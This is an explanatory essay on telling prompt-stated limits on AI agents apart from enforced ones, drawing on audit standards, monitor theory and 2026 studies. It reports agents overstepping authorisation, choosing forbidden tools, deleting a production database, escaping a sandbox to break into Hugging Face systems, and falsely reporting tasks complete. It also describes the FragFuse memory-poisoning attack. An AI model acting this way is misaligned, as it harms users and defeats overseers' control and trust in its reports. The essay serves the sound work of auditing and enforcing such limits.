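# Checking whether AI agents' step limits and tool restrictions are really enforced

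## How an agent runs and where its limits are written

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. When it is connected to software that can read a file, search a database or send a payment, and the results are fed back to it, it can carry out a task of many steps without anyone typing in between. Companies that deploy agents usually limit how many steps they may take and which tools they may use. Some of these limits are only instructions that the model reads, while others are rules in software that hold whatever text the model produces. The two can look alike from the outside for months. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a limit on behalf of people who rely on it, has to find out which kind a company has.

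Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that handles one customer ticket at a time. The agent has five tools: `read_order` looks up an order, `search_docs` searches the shop's help pages, `draft_reply` prepares an answer, `issue_refund` pays money back, and a command shell runs any command on the agent's machine. The shop's written policy is "at most 20 steps per ticket; never issue refunds". The agent can easily end up with a refund tool despite this policy if a developer connects the shop's whole order system, including the refund function, and another department adds the policy later.

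### One ticket, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds a prompt from the system prompt (standing text from whoever deploys the agent, here the shop's instructions and policy), the tool definitions, and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

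A tool call is a short piece of structured text that gives a function's name and arguments, such as `read_order` and an order number. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems when the model produces it. The harness reads the request, runs the function or blocks it, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. On the second pass the model requests `search_docs` to find the rules on breakages, and on the third it requests `draft_reply`. On the fourth it produces a closing message with no tool call, and the harness ends the run.

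One pass through the loop is a turn, so this ticket took four. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on them, counts turns the same way. In a real example it gives, Claude fixes some failing tests in four turns. In the first, it requests a test run, which shows three failures; in the second, it requests two files; in the third, it requests an edit and another test run; and in the fourth, it reports in plain text that the tests pass. The third turn contains two tool calls, so the shop's word "steps" could mean turns or tool calls. Bolin, however, uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the final answer, which might include hundreds of tool calls.

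The run above ended because the model stopped calling tools. On an open-ended task, nothing else in Anthropic's loop ends a run unless a developer sets a cap.

The model also has no memory of its own between turns. Codex resends the conversation with every request, so the prompt grows as the run goes on. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Engineers call this compaction. Anthropic warns that it may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the shop had typed its refund policy into the first message of a long ticket, the policy could be lost partway through.

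### Subagents and tools from elsewhere

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, which each do part of the work in their own loop. In the Agent SDK, as Anthropic describes it, only a subagent's final message returns to the agent that started it. The shop's agent might give a subagent a long search of the help pages and get one paragraph back. The main conversation then contains none of the subagent's tool calls, so an auditor who reads only that conversation misses part of the run. Subagents can also start their own subagents, so a single prompt can produce a tree of agents.

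Tools often come from software that the harness's developer did not write. The common standard for connecting them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which divides the work between a host (the application that contains the agent), clients inside the host, and servers that offer tools. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) dates its introduction by Anthropic to 2024. Granados writes that without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out.

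The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) describes how a client requests a server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and a schema of permitted arguments for each one. The model sees these descriptions. When it requests a tool, the client passes the name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result. In the shop, `read_order` and `issue_refund` could both be on one MCP server that belongs to the order system.

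The Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions in its version of 28 July 2026, and each request is now sent independently with its own identifying data. A server that counts an agent's steps therefore can't rely on the connection to link one call to the next. If the shop wanted its order system to stop answering after 20 calls on the same ticket, every call would have to include something that identifies the ticket.

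### Four places for a limit

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it in the text that the model reads, as the shop does when it pastes its policy into the system prompt. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because it rests entirely on the model's compliance. Such text can also describe a limit that is enforced elsewhere. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can reach, and it inserts a message explaining the sandbox to the model before the user's first message. Deleting that message doesn't affect the sandbox, and if someone switches off the sandbox but leaves the message in, the model reads about restrictions that are no longer enforced.

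A developer can also limit an agent through its list of tools. The harness sends the model a definition of each available tool, and the shop could leave `issue_refund` out. Anthropic notes that a tool missing from a subagent's list "isn't in the subagent's session at all", so the subagent works without it and no permission prompt or error appears. But if the developer writes no list, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents.

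The harness applies its settings after the model has responded. The Agent SDK has a cap on turns, a cap on spending, and a list of forbidden tools that it blocks regardless of other settings. With a cap of two turns, the test-fixing run would have stopped before the edit. Anthropic describes a series of checks on tool calls, starting with hooks, which are functions that the developer supplies. A hook can deny a call outright, but if it approves one, the harness still applies its deny rules. When the harness blocks a call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The shop's agent has a shell, so it may well have another way to do what was blocked.

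The sandbox, the agent's credentials, and the services it calls can also impose limits outside the harness. The shop could give its agent a payment key that allows look-ups but not refunds. The payment service would then reject any refund request made with that key, whether it came through `issue_refund` or a shell command. The MCP specification requires servers to control access and limit the rate of calls, and allows them to list only the tools that a caller's authorization permits. But some servers may not follow the specification, and the harness may not make up for their lapses. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

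Here is the shop's policy in each of the four places.

| Place | "At most 20 steps per ticket" | "Never issue refunds" |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | A sentence in the system prompt | A sentence in the system prompt |
| List of tools | No equivalent, since a list carries no count | No `issue_refund` on the list |
| Harness settings | A cap of 20 turns on each ticket's run | A deny rule for `issue_refund` |
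| Outside the harness | A time limit on the sandbox, or a spending cap on the key to the model | A payment key without refund rights |

The entries in a column are not equivalent. A time limit or a spending cap only approximates a 20-step limit, and a deny rule for one tool does not restrict what the shell can do.

Sometimes a limit can't be set at the outermost place. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to a model provider in March 2026 and used up roughly $600,000 in credits over three weeks. At the time there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key, so a runaway agent with the same key would have had no spending cap either.

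### What auditors mean by assurance

Suppose the shop tells its payment processor that the agent cannot issue refunds. The processor may want assurance beyond the shop's word, and accountants have a settled meaning for that term. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria. The conclusion should make people other than the responsible party more confident. Assurance therefore requires a claim, criteria, evidence and a checker's conclusion. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses the word more loosely, for ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" the trustworthiness of AI systems, and includes the firms that develop or deploy a system among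 those who can do this.

People tend to skip defining the terms of the claim. The shop and the checker need to agree on whether store credit counts as a refund, whether a drafted reply promising a refund counts as one, whether a step is a turn or a tool call, and whether a subagent's steps count. Until they do, they can't use evidence to determine whether the claim is true.

Auditors ask two separate questions about a control, which is any procedure or mechanism meant to prevent or catch errors. They ask whether the control would meet its objective if it operated as prescribed (design effectiveness) and whether it did operate that way (operating effectiveness). Both questions appear in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing the controls behind a company's financial reporting.

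A deny rule for `issue_refund` has a design flaw if the shell can reach the payment service with a key that allows refunds, even if the rule itself works every time. A payment key without refund rights is a better design. If an engineer swaps in a key with full rights and forgets about it for two weeks, the control does not operate during that time. Either failure can exist without a refund being issued, so an empty refund log can't rule out either one.

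The PCAOB largely had human staff in mind, and its test of whether a control operates includes whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. For a rule in a harness, the nearest equivalent is whether every run used the same code and configuration. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, provided that the company's general IT controls are effective. That condition matters a lot for agents, because changing one line of configuration can remove a limit.

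PCAOB also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching the control at work, inspecting documents and independently performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective, so the shop's developer saying that the agent can't issue refunds is not enough either. Asking the agent gives even weaker evidence, because the model can't directly read the harness's settings. Tests over a longer period also give more evidence than tests over a shorter one.

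Technology companies encounter the same distinction in SOC 2, a US scheme for reporting on service providers' controls. According to Deloitte, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls and whether they were in place on a single date, while a Type 2 report adds tests of how they operated over six to twelve months. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) notes that the Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results.

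METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a report of the first type and covers the platform on which METR runs evaluations of AI models. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that as of 1 August 2025 METR had suitably designed its controls to meet its security commitments, "if its controls operated effectively as of that date" and if Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, did its part. Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's part.

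The key was stolen seven months later. The theft doesn't show that any audited control failed, because the key was on a researcher's personal server and the report's scope excluded developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. The researcher had deliberately put a dashboard for running agents on the public internet, behind a Google login. A bug in the dashboard's code silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone could get in. An auditor who asked about access that week would presumably have been told that the dashboard required a login.

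## A limit that is stated and a limit that is enforced

While the login on METR's dashboard was broken, visitors were still required to log in, but no software enforced the rule. An agent's step limit or tool restriction can also be stated without being enforced. To check for this, an auditor needs a definition of enforcement that doesn't depend on how the agent has behaved so far.

We can define enforcement by treating a run as a sequence of actions. The run for the broken-mug ticket was `read_order`, `search_docs`, `draft_reply`, and stop. A policy is a test that any sequence passes or fails. "Never issue refunds" fails every sequence with a refund in it, and "at most 20 tool calls" fails every sequence with 21 or more. A system enforces a policy if it can't produce a failing sequence, whatever text the model outputs. A limit that exists only as text for the model to read is an instructed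 limit, even if the agent has never broken it.

### What a monitor can guarantee

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. He proved that all such policies are safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which no continuation can satisfy the policy.

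Both of the shop's rules qualify. For the refund ban, *i* is the position of the first refund, and for the cap on tool calls, it is the position of the 21st call. The monitor needs only a counter and a list of tool names. When the model requests a 21st call, the monitor blocks it, so only 20 calls run. If the cap counts turns instead, the harness has to end the run, because the model's response to a blocked call would be another turn. Rules about what an agent may do given what it has already done also qualify, as Basin et al. (2012) note. For example, the shop could allow a refund only after `read_order` has run on the same order. The monitor would then have to record which orders the agent has looked up.

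"The customer's problem gets solved" is not a safety property, because no finite part of a run can prove it was violated. However long an agent has gone without making progress, its next action might solve the problem. A monitor that can only block actions also can't make the agent solve it. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. A monitor that blocks every action would satisfy both of the shop's rules, so proving that a limit holds doesn't show that the agent is useful.

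Time limits are harder to enforce. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A breach shows up in finite time, so this is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program. The shop can therefore enforce "the agent does nothing after ten minutes", provided that the harness can also kill a command that is still running, but it can't enforce "the customer has an answer within ten minutes".

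### What the monitor has to be like

Schneider's result covers what is possible in principle. An earlier report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), set out what a working monitor requires. It described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may use. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

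Anderson argued that the monitor must be small because otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly in all cases. He criticised a Honeywell operating system in which a hardware check confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the supervisor program, which handled users' input and output, ran with the check suspended. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would not solve the problem, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to vet.

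The requirement that a check must always run is usually called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They included start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they distrusted systems that remember an earlier approval, since someone may have withdrawn it. Schneider adds that a rule has to cover everything people mean by its words. A rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the shop, "refund" has to cover `issue_refund`, a shell command that reaches the payment service, and the same calls from a subagent.

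Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless something grants it. If a list of permissions contains a mistake, the system tends to refuse something it should allow, and somebody soon complains. Nobody may notice a mistake in a list of prohibitions, because it tends to let something through. For example, if a developer later adds a second refund tool under another name, a deny rule for `issue_refund` won't block it, but a list of permitted tools will, because the new tool isn't on the list.

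### One tool call through a monitor

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor placed just before the harness runs a tool. Suppose the shop has installed it and the model generates a call to `issue_refund` for the mug.

FORGE first suspends the call. It finds the model's message that produced the call and waits until its own record of the run includes everything up to that message. Then it gathers facts about the tool and its arguments, the authenticated identity behind the request, and the earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced the call. It evaluates the shop's rules on those facts. If any rule denies the call, even if another allows it, FORGE blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent. If some rule allows the call and none denies it, the tool runs. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the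 default the shop has chosen. By Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, that default should be to refuse. None of these steps requires the policy to be in the model's context or the model to interpret it correctly. In a customer-service test, the check typically took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on complete mediation and on faithful observation, which means that the facts supplied to the rules are true. If the order system recorded refunds as "adjustments", the rule could work as written and still allow them. FORGE also misses network connections that an agent's code opens without using the software libraries FORGE covers. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against attacks hidden in tool results, the few that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in that setup. The shop's agent could likewise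 promise a refund in writing without calling any tool.

Even an accurate check doesn't enforce a limit if the agent can skip it or if it runs only after the action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checker itself and may skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the checker. Suppose the shop wrote a `check_policy` tool and told the agent to use it before every refund. Even if the code were flawless, the model could leave out the call, so this would be an instructed limit. A nightly script that searches the logs for refunds wouldn't limit the agent either, because it would only find refunds the shop had already paid.

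### Clear rules and vague ones

Baracaldo sorts policies on a grid by how precisely they are defined, from concrete to fuzzy, and how firmly they are enforced. Hard enforcement is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, while soft enforcement relies on a machine-learning model and can fail at random. Some rules for the shop's agent would fit on the grid as follows.

| | Soft enforcement | Hard enforcement |
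|---|---|---|
| Concrete rule | "Never issue refunds" in the system prompt | A payment key without refund rights |
| Fuzzy rule | A second model that screens replies for flattery | No known mechanism |

Baracaldo objects to relying on instructions to the model when a hard mechanism is available. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access control would have stopped it. She accepts soft mechanisms where no hard one exists, as with sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree). Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy, and no deterministic mechanism detects it, so a soft one is the best that anyone can do. Between these two cases, she places systems that split a complex instruction into small pieces and verify the model's work on each.

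Some mechanisms block actions reliably but depend on a fallible model to decide which actions to block. Suppose the harness sends each proposed refund to a second model and blocks it unless that model approves. The first model can't ignore the block, but the second can be wrong or be tricked. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless text in the agent's long-term memory. It got past all three of the model-based guard systems that its developers tried it on. A system called Conseca instead has a language model write the rules for each task and ordinary code apply them, so the code may apply a wrong rule exactly as written. An auditor therefore has to find out separately what decides whether an action is allowed and what blocks it.

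### Whether a prompt can count as a control

Kaptein and colleagues argue that a prompt is not an enforcement mechanism. They define a policy as a function that takes the agent, its path so far, its proposed next action, and any information shared across the organisation's agents, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. A list of permitted tools is a simple case that uses only the agent and the type of action. A step cap uses the length of the path, and in their version the probability rises with each step and reaches 1 at the maximum. A prompt doesn't fit this definition because it only changes how likely the model is to propose an action, without evaluating the action.

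Even if the shop's prompt reduces the chance of an improper refund to one ticket in 10,000, the shop should still expect about five improper refunds over 50,000 tickets. If the tickets are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a customer who finds wording that works can use it again. If the payment key can't make refunds, the expected number made with that key is zero, however many refund requests the model sends.

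The argument that a prompt is not a control can be set out in four premises:

1. A control on an action must be able to stop the action when the model requests it.
2. A sentence in the prompt can affect the action only by changing what the model outputs.
3. No wording makes the forbidden request impossible.
4. Once the model has output the request, the sentence has no further effect, and the harness runs the tool.

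So the sentence can't stop the action in exactly the cases where the shop needs it stopped. The second and fourth premises describe how the loop works. The third is a claim about models, and Baracaldo lists several ways an instruction can fail, including random errors, text planted by an attacker, and a model pursuing its task at all costs.

The first premise is the most disputable. Auditors accept controls that people carry out, even though a clerk who has read "no refunds" can disobey, so a prompt might count as a control in the same way as a staff instruction. But an auditor tests whether a competent person performs such a control, and would be unlikely to accept the written instruction alone. In the shop's case, the agent would also have to enforce the restriction on itself. A prompt can probably count as a control in the loose sense that it lowers the error rate, and the shop can measure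 by how much. It can't support a claim that the agent is unable to issue refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly thought it a mistake to say that computers provided any security if their features prevented accidents but wouldn't stop a determined user.

For some rules, a low error rate is enough. If the shop wants replies to use the customer's first name, an occasional lapse does almost no harm. Kaptein and colleagues allow for this with a risk budget, the expected number of violations an organisation will tolerate. But the shop has to know its error rate, and breaches may leave no visible sign. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a customer-service agent on simulated airline tasks and found that 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without an error from any tool. Low stakes are also a poor reason to leave a step cap or a refund ban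 to the prompt, since both take little work to enforce.

Relying on the prompt alone is easier to justify when a rule is vague, because often there is no other way to apply it. Even so, a developer can sometimes enforce a concrete substitute. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, though it blocks some acceptable runs. For example, "Be careful with refunds" is too vague to test. A ban on all refunds would guarantee that the agent is never careless with them, but would also block refunds that customers deserve. "No refund over $20 without a manager's approval" blocks less and leaves small refunds to the model's judgement. Someone has to choose and write the substitute, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that a language model given this job may omit a clause or misstate a condition.

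### Whether hard checks make agents less useful

Another objection is that an agent that keeps getting blocked will finish less of its work. Reddy and his co-authors tested this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. The tools in these tasks run any well-formed request, so the model can cancel a booking even when the airline's written policy forbids it.

They added four gates, short pieces of code that read the proposed call and the database before the call runs. One gate blocked cancellations that the policy forbade. The others checked baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before altering it. When a gate blocked a call, the agent received a reason and could try something else.

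GPT-4o mini, a cheap and by then old model, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 trials without the gates and 42.0% with them. A repeat with 750 trials per condition gave 30.8% and 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, getting 26% of tasks right five times out of five, up from 8%. The much stronger GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that comparison only once, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points.

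Blocking tool calls can raise success here because the benchmark grades the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation fails the task, and blocking it gives the agent another chance. In one task, the simulated customer tells a false story to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 trials, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The gate checked only the booking, so the story could not affect whether the call was blocked.

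*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from checking each call while the model was still generating it and making the model retry if the call broke a rule. Success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. However, the paper counts a task as a success only if the agent also followed the policy, so better compliance raises the score partly by definition.

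The results for FORGE are more mixed. On the airline tasks, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in tool results, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. But success on tasks without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and to 33.2% under a stricter policy. The objection therefore holds for some rules. A check on whether a booking qualifies for cancellation should not hinder an honest customer if the code is correct, but a rule that restricts what an agent may do after reading untrusted text will also block legitimate work.

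The code that enforces a limit can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation gate had blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate blocked were ones the agent should have made. On one task, the agent kept running into a gate without finding a permitted alternative and failed all five trials. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks where gates had blocked calls. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop could be due to chance, but a bug in the gates had also blocked some corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

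Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved the same gain, and some of the gain may have come from the explanations the gates returned rather than from the blocks. They built the gates to fail open, so if a gate crashes, the harness records the error and runs the call anyway. This avoids false blocks in an experiment, but in the shop, a damaged order record could crash the refund check and the refund would still go out.

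## What models do with a limit that exists only in the prompt

The argument that a prompt is not a control depends partly on the claim that no wording makes a forbidden request impossible. The shop's rate of one improper refund in 10,000 tickets was only an illustration, but in 2026 several groups measured how often agents break limits that nothing enforces. They found violations in anywhere from zero to more than half of runs, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they built their tests.

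### Forbidden tools in plain view

To test tool restrictions, Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, sorted 507 tools from services such as Stripe and GitHub into domains such as payments and analytics, and allowed an agent to use the tools of only one domain. Uppala then wrote 200 requests designed to lead the agent to choose a tool from another domain. Some named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and some led up to it with a harmless first request. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an analytics agent, chose the refund tool after a person claiming to be the chief financial officer told it to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund.

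Each request listed 71 to 182 tools, and the model had to pick one. With no guidance, Qwen 2.5 7B picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B in 66.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68.5%. Uppala then listed the permitted tools by name in the system prompt and forbade all others. The rates fell to 37.0% for Qwen, 4.0% for Llama and 11.5% for Haiku. When a proxy between the models and the tools hid the forbidden ones, the rate was 0% for all three.

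The rates without guidance are a baseline. They don't measure disobedience, since nobody had told the models about a restriction, but they are easy to misquote. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites the range of 48.5% to 68.5% as the result of "prompt-only control", although the prompt in those runs contained no control.

The 0% isn't really a measurement either, because a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. Running 20 tasks would have given the same result as 200. Lee and Lee report a similarly lopsided result with trade data. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the prompt stated the rule, and in none of 105 when code applied the rule at the tool call. The prompt could hardly have kept the data from the model, which has to read the data before it can apply the rule. But the code let sensitive values through in all seven cases where they were outside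 the named fields.

The informative results of Uppala's experiment are therefore the rates with the allowlist, 4.0% to 37.0%. They probably overstate what would happen in use, because the models had to call a tool. Uppala also ran a version in which the models could choose not to, which included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The remaining calls were not necessarily violations, because some may have been to permitted tools. Llama called a permitted tool in 71% of these requests even when it was shown no others, presumably to no purpose. Haiku's result may also partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it handled fewer than one in five of the legitimate requests exactly right.

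Uppala also tried only one prompt template. Two of the models are small, and none is near the frontier of late 2026. Still, the results are a reason not to guess a model's compliance from its general ability. Under forced choice, Llama kept to the allowlist better than Haiku did, and Haiku picked a forbidden tool in 22% of the requests that claimed special authority.

### A rules file and a gate

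Newer agents doing more ordinary work broke prompt-only limits much less often. Coding agents read a rules file, which is a text file of standing instructions in the project's folder. For *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) wrote a 278-word rules file and published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on small programming projects with this file, with no file, or with a neutral file of about the same length.

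All of these agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations. In one, a service refused a request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have worked. In another, the agent's access token didn't work, but a more powerful one was in a nearby file. The other two were a planted instruction to send the token elsewhere and a file recommending an invented software package. For each of these runs, the rules file included an extra rule about that temptation. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts and, for the three temptations that involved a network service, put a gate in front of the service. This gate was a filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests without using a model.

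In 90 runs behind the gate, agents tried to cross the limit in five, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. All five were OpenCode runs, and in one of them the agent sent seven requests to a destructive route. Three of the five runs had no rules file and two had it, which is no evidence about the file's effect either way. Each arm had only 15 runs per temptation, and Dhuri's rules required at least 20 for a verdict.

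An error in the run script caused a more serious problem. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate, but at the three network temptations the script ran them only with it. The experiment therefore can't show how often forbidden requests from an agent with the rules file would have reached the service without the gate. Only the neutral-file arm ran without the gate at these temptations, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. The service refused them in three of the seven.

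One result does suggest that the file had an effect. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, though OpenCode tried once and the gate blocked it. Five runs of each kind are too few to establish that the file made the difference.

The file's clearest effect was on Codex CLI, which scored 67.7% on hidden tests of its programming work when it had the file and 99.0% when it didn't. For Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, the difference was under 2.5 points. One line of the file required an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, on any operation that a caller might retry. Another required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI added the key where the tasks hadn't mentioned one, and the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11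 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

Dhuri concedes that this was a defensible reading of the file. But the other agents interpreted the same words differently, which is a problem for anyone relying on them as a limit. If the shop switches to a new model, "never issue refunds" may be applied slightly differently even though nobody has edited it.

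### When the user leaves the limit unsaid

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. They listed beforehand which actions would count as unauthorised, then ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

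By design, the test environment blocked none of these actions, so the 19.2% rate applies when only instructions limit the agent. It isn't the rate at which agents break explicit rules, because agents sometimes had to infer the limit. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The user had not authorised posting, but the agent had to infer that this made it out of bounds. An agent has much less to infer from the shop's ban on refunds.

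Zhang and colleagues' data don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep its authorisation in one, because every task was based on a case in which some agent had already overstepped. Ordinary tasks should produce a lower rate. But the researchers counted only the actions on their lists and would have missed any other oversteps.

The comparisons between conditions are more useful to an auditor than the headline figure. Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction, so an auditor who tests only with attacks may miss the more common failure. Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), but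 the agents decided when to ask, and runs that were already more cautious may have included more questions.

### How much a clear prompt can do

If agents overstep because they misjudge an unstated limit, stating the limit should help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this with harmless jobs such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some production credentials. They prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a paragraph that set out what the user had consented to. With Claude Code as the harness, adding the paragraph cut the share of scenarios with an out-of-scope action from 17.1% to 0.0% for GLM-4.6, from 15.8% to 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 21.1% to 3.9% for MiniMax-M2.7.

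This is the best controlled evidence in favour of prompts, since only the paragraph differed. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper bound. In a larger set that also varied the style of the request, the clutter in the folder and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Zero violations in 76 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

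OpenAI reports a much larger reduction. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts the reduction at "over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. The underlying source, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says the result comes from "preliminary experiments" and names the Codex harness instead. It says the rate "can drop" to less than one per cent of the baseline when the production set-up replaces the lighter, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

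Neither document gives the baseline or the number of runs. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. If the production harness blocks some actions outright, part of the reduction comes from enforcement. The remaining incidents could matter too. If the baseline were one run in two, a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 200, which is impressive for a prompt but far too often for an agent to break into other people's servers.

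Even so, limits are worth stating in the prompt. A paragraph on scope takes almost no effort to write, and it can cover judgements that are hard to put in a rule, such as which old files somebody still needs. It also reduces how often an enforced limit has to block an action.

### Step and spending budgets

The shop's other rule is a maximum of 20 steps per ticket. Few researchers have measured whether agents keep to a step or tool-call budget stated only in the prompt, and the direct measurements use small models. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The harness showed the model its total and remaining budget at every turn but did not stop it from exceeding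 that budget.

With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model solved its task within budget in 37% of runs and the smaller one in 19%. These figures understate compliance because they count runs that stayed within budget but failed the task as failures. The researchers report compliance separately for token budgets, where the larger model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training with penalties for exceeding the budget helped considerably, but no method produced perfect compliance across all budgets and settings.

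Some of the trained agents also made more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. This is a sensible way to meet a step budget, but in the shop it would satisfy the policy if a "step" is a turn and could break it if a "step" is a tool call.

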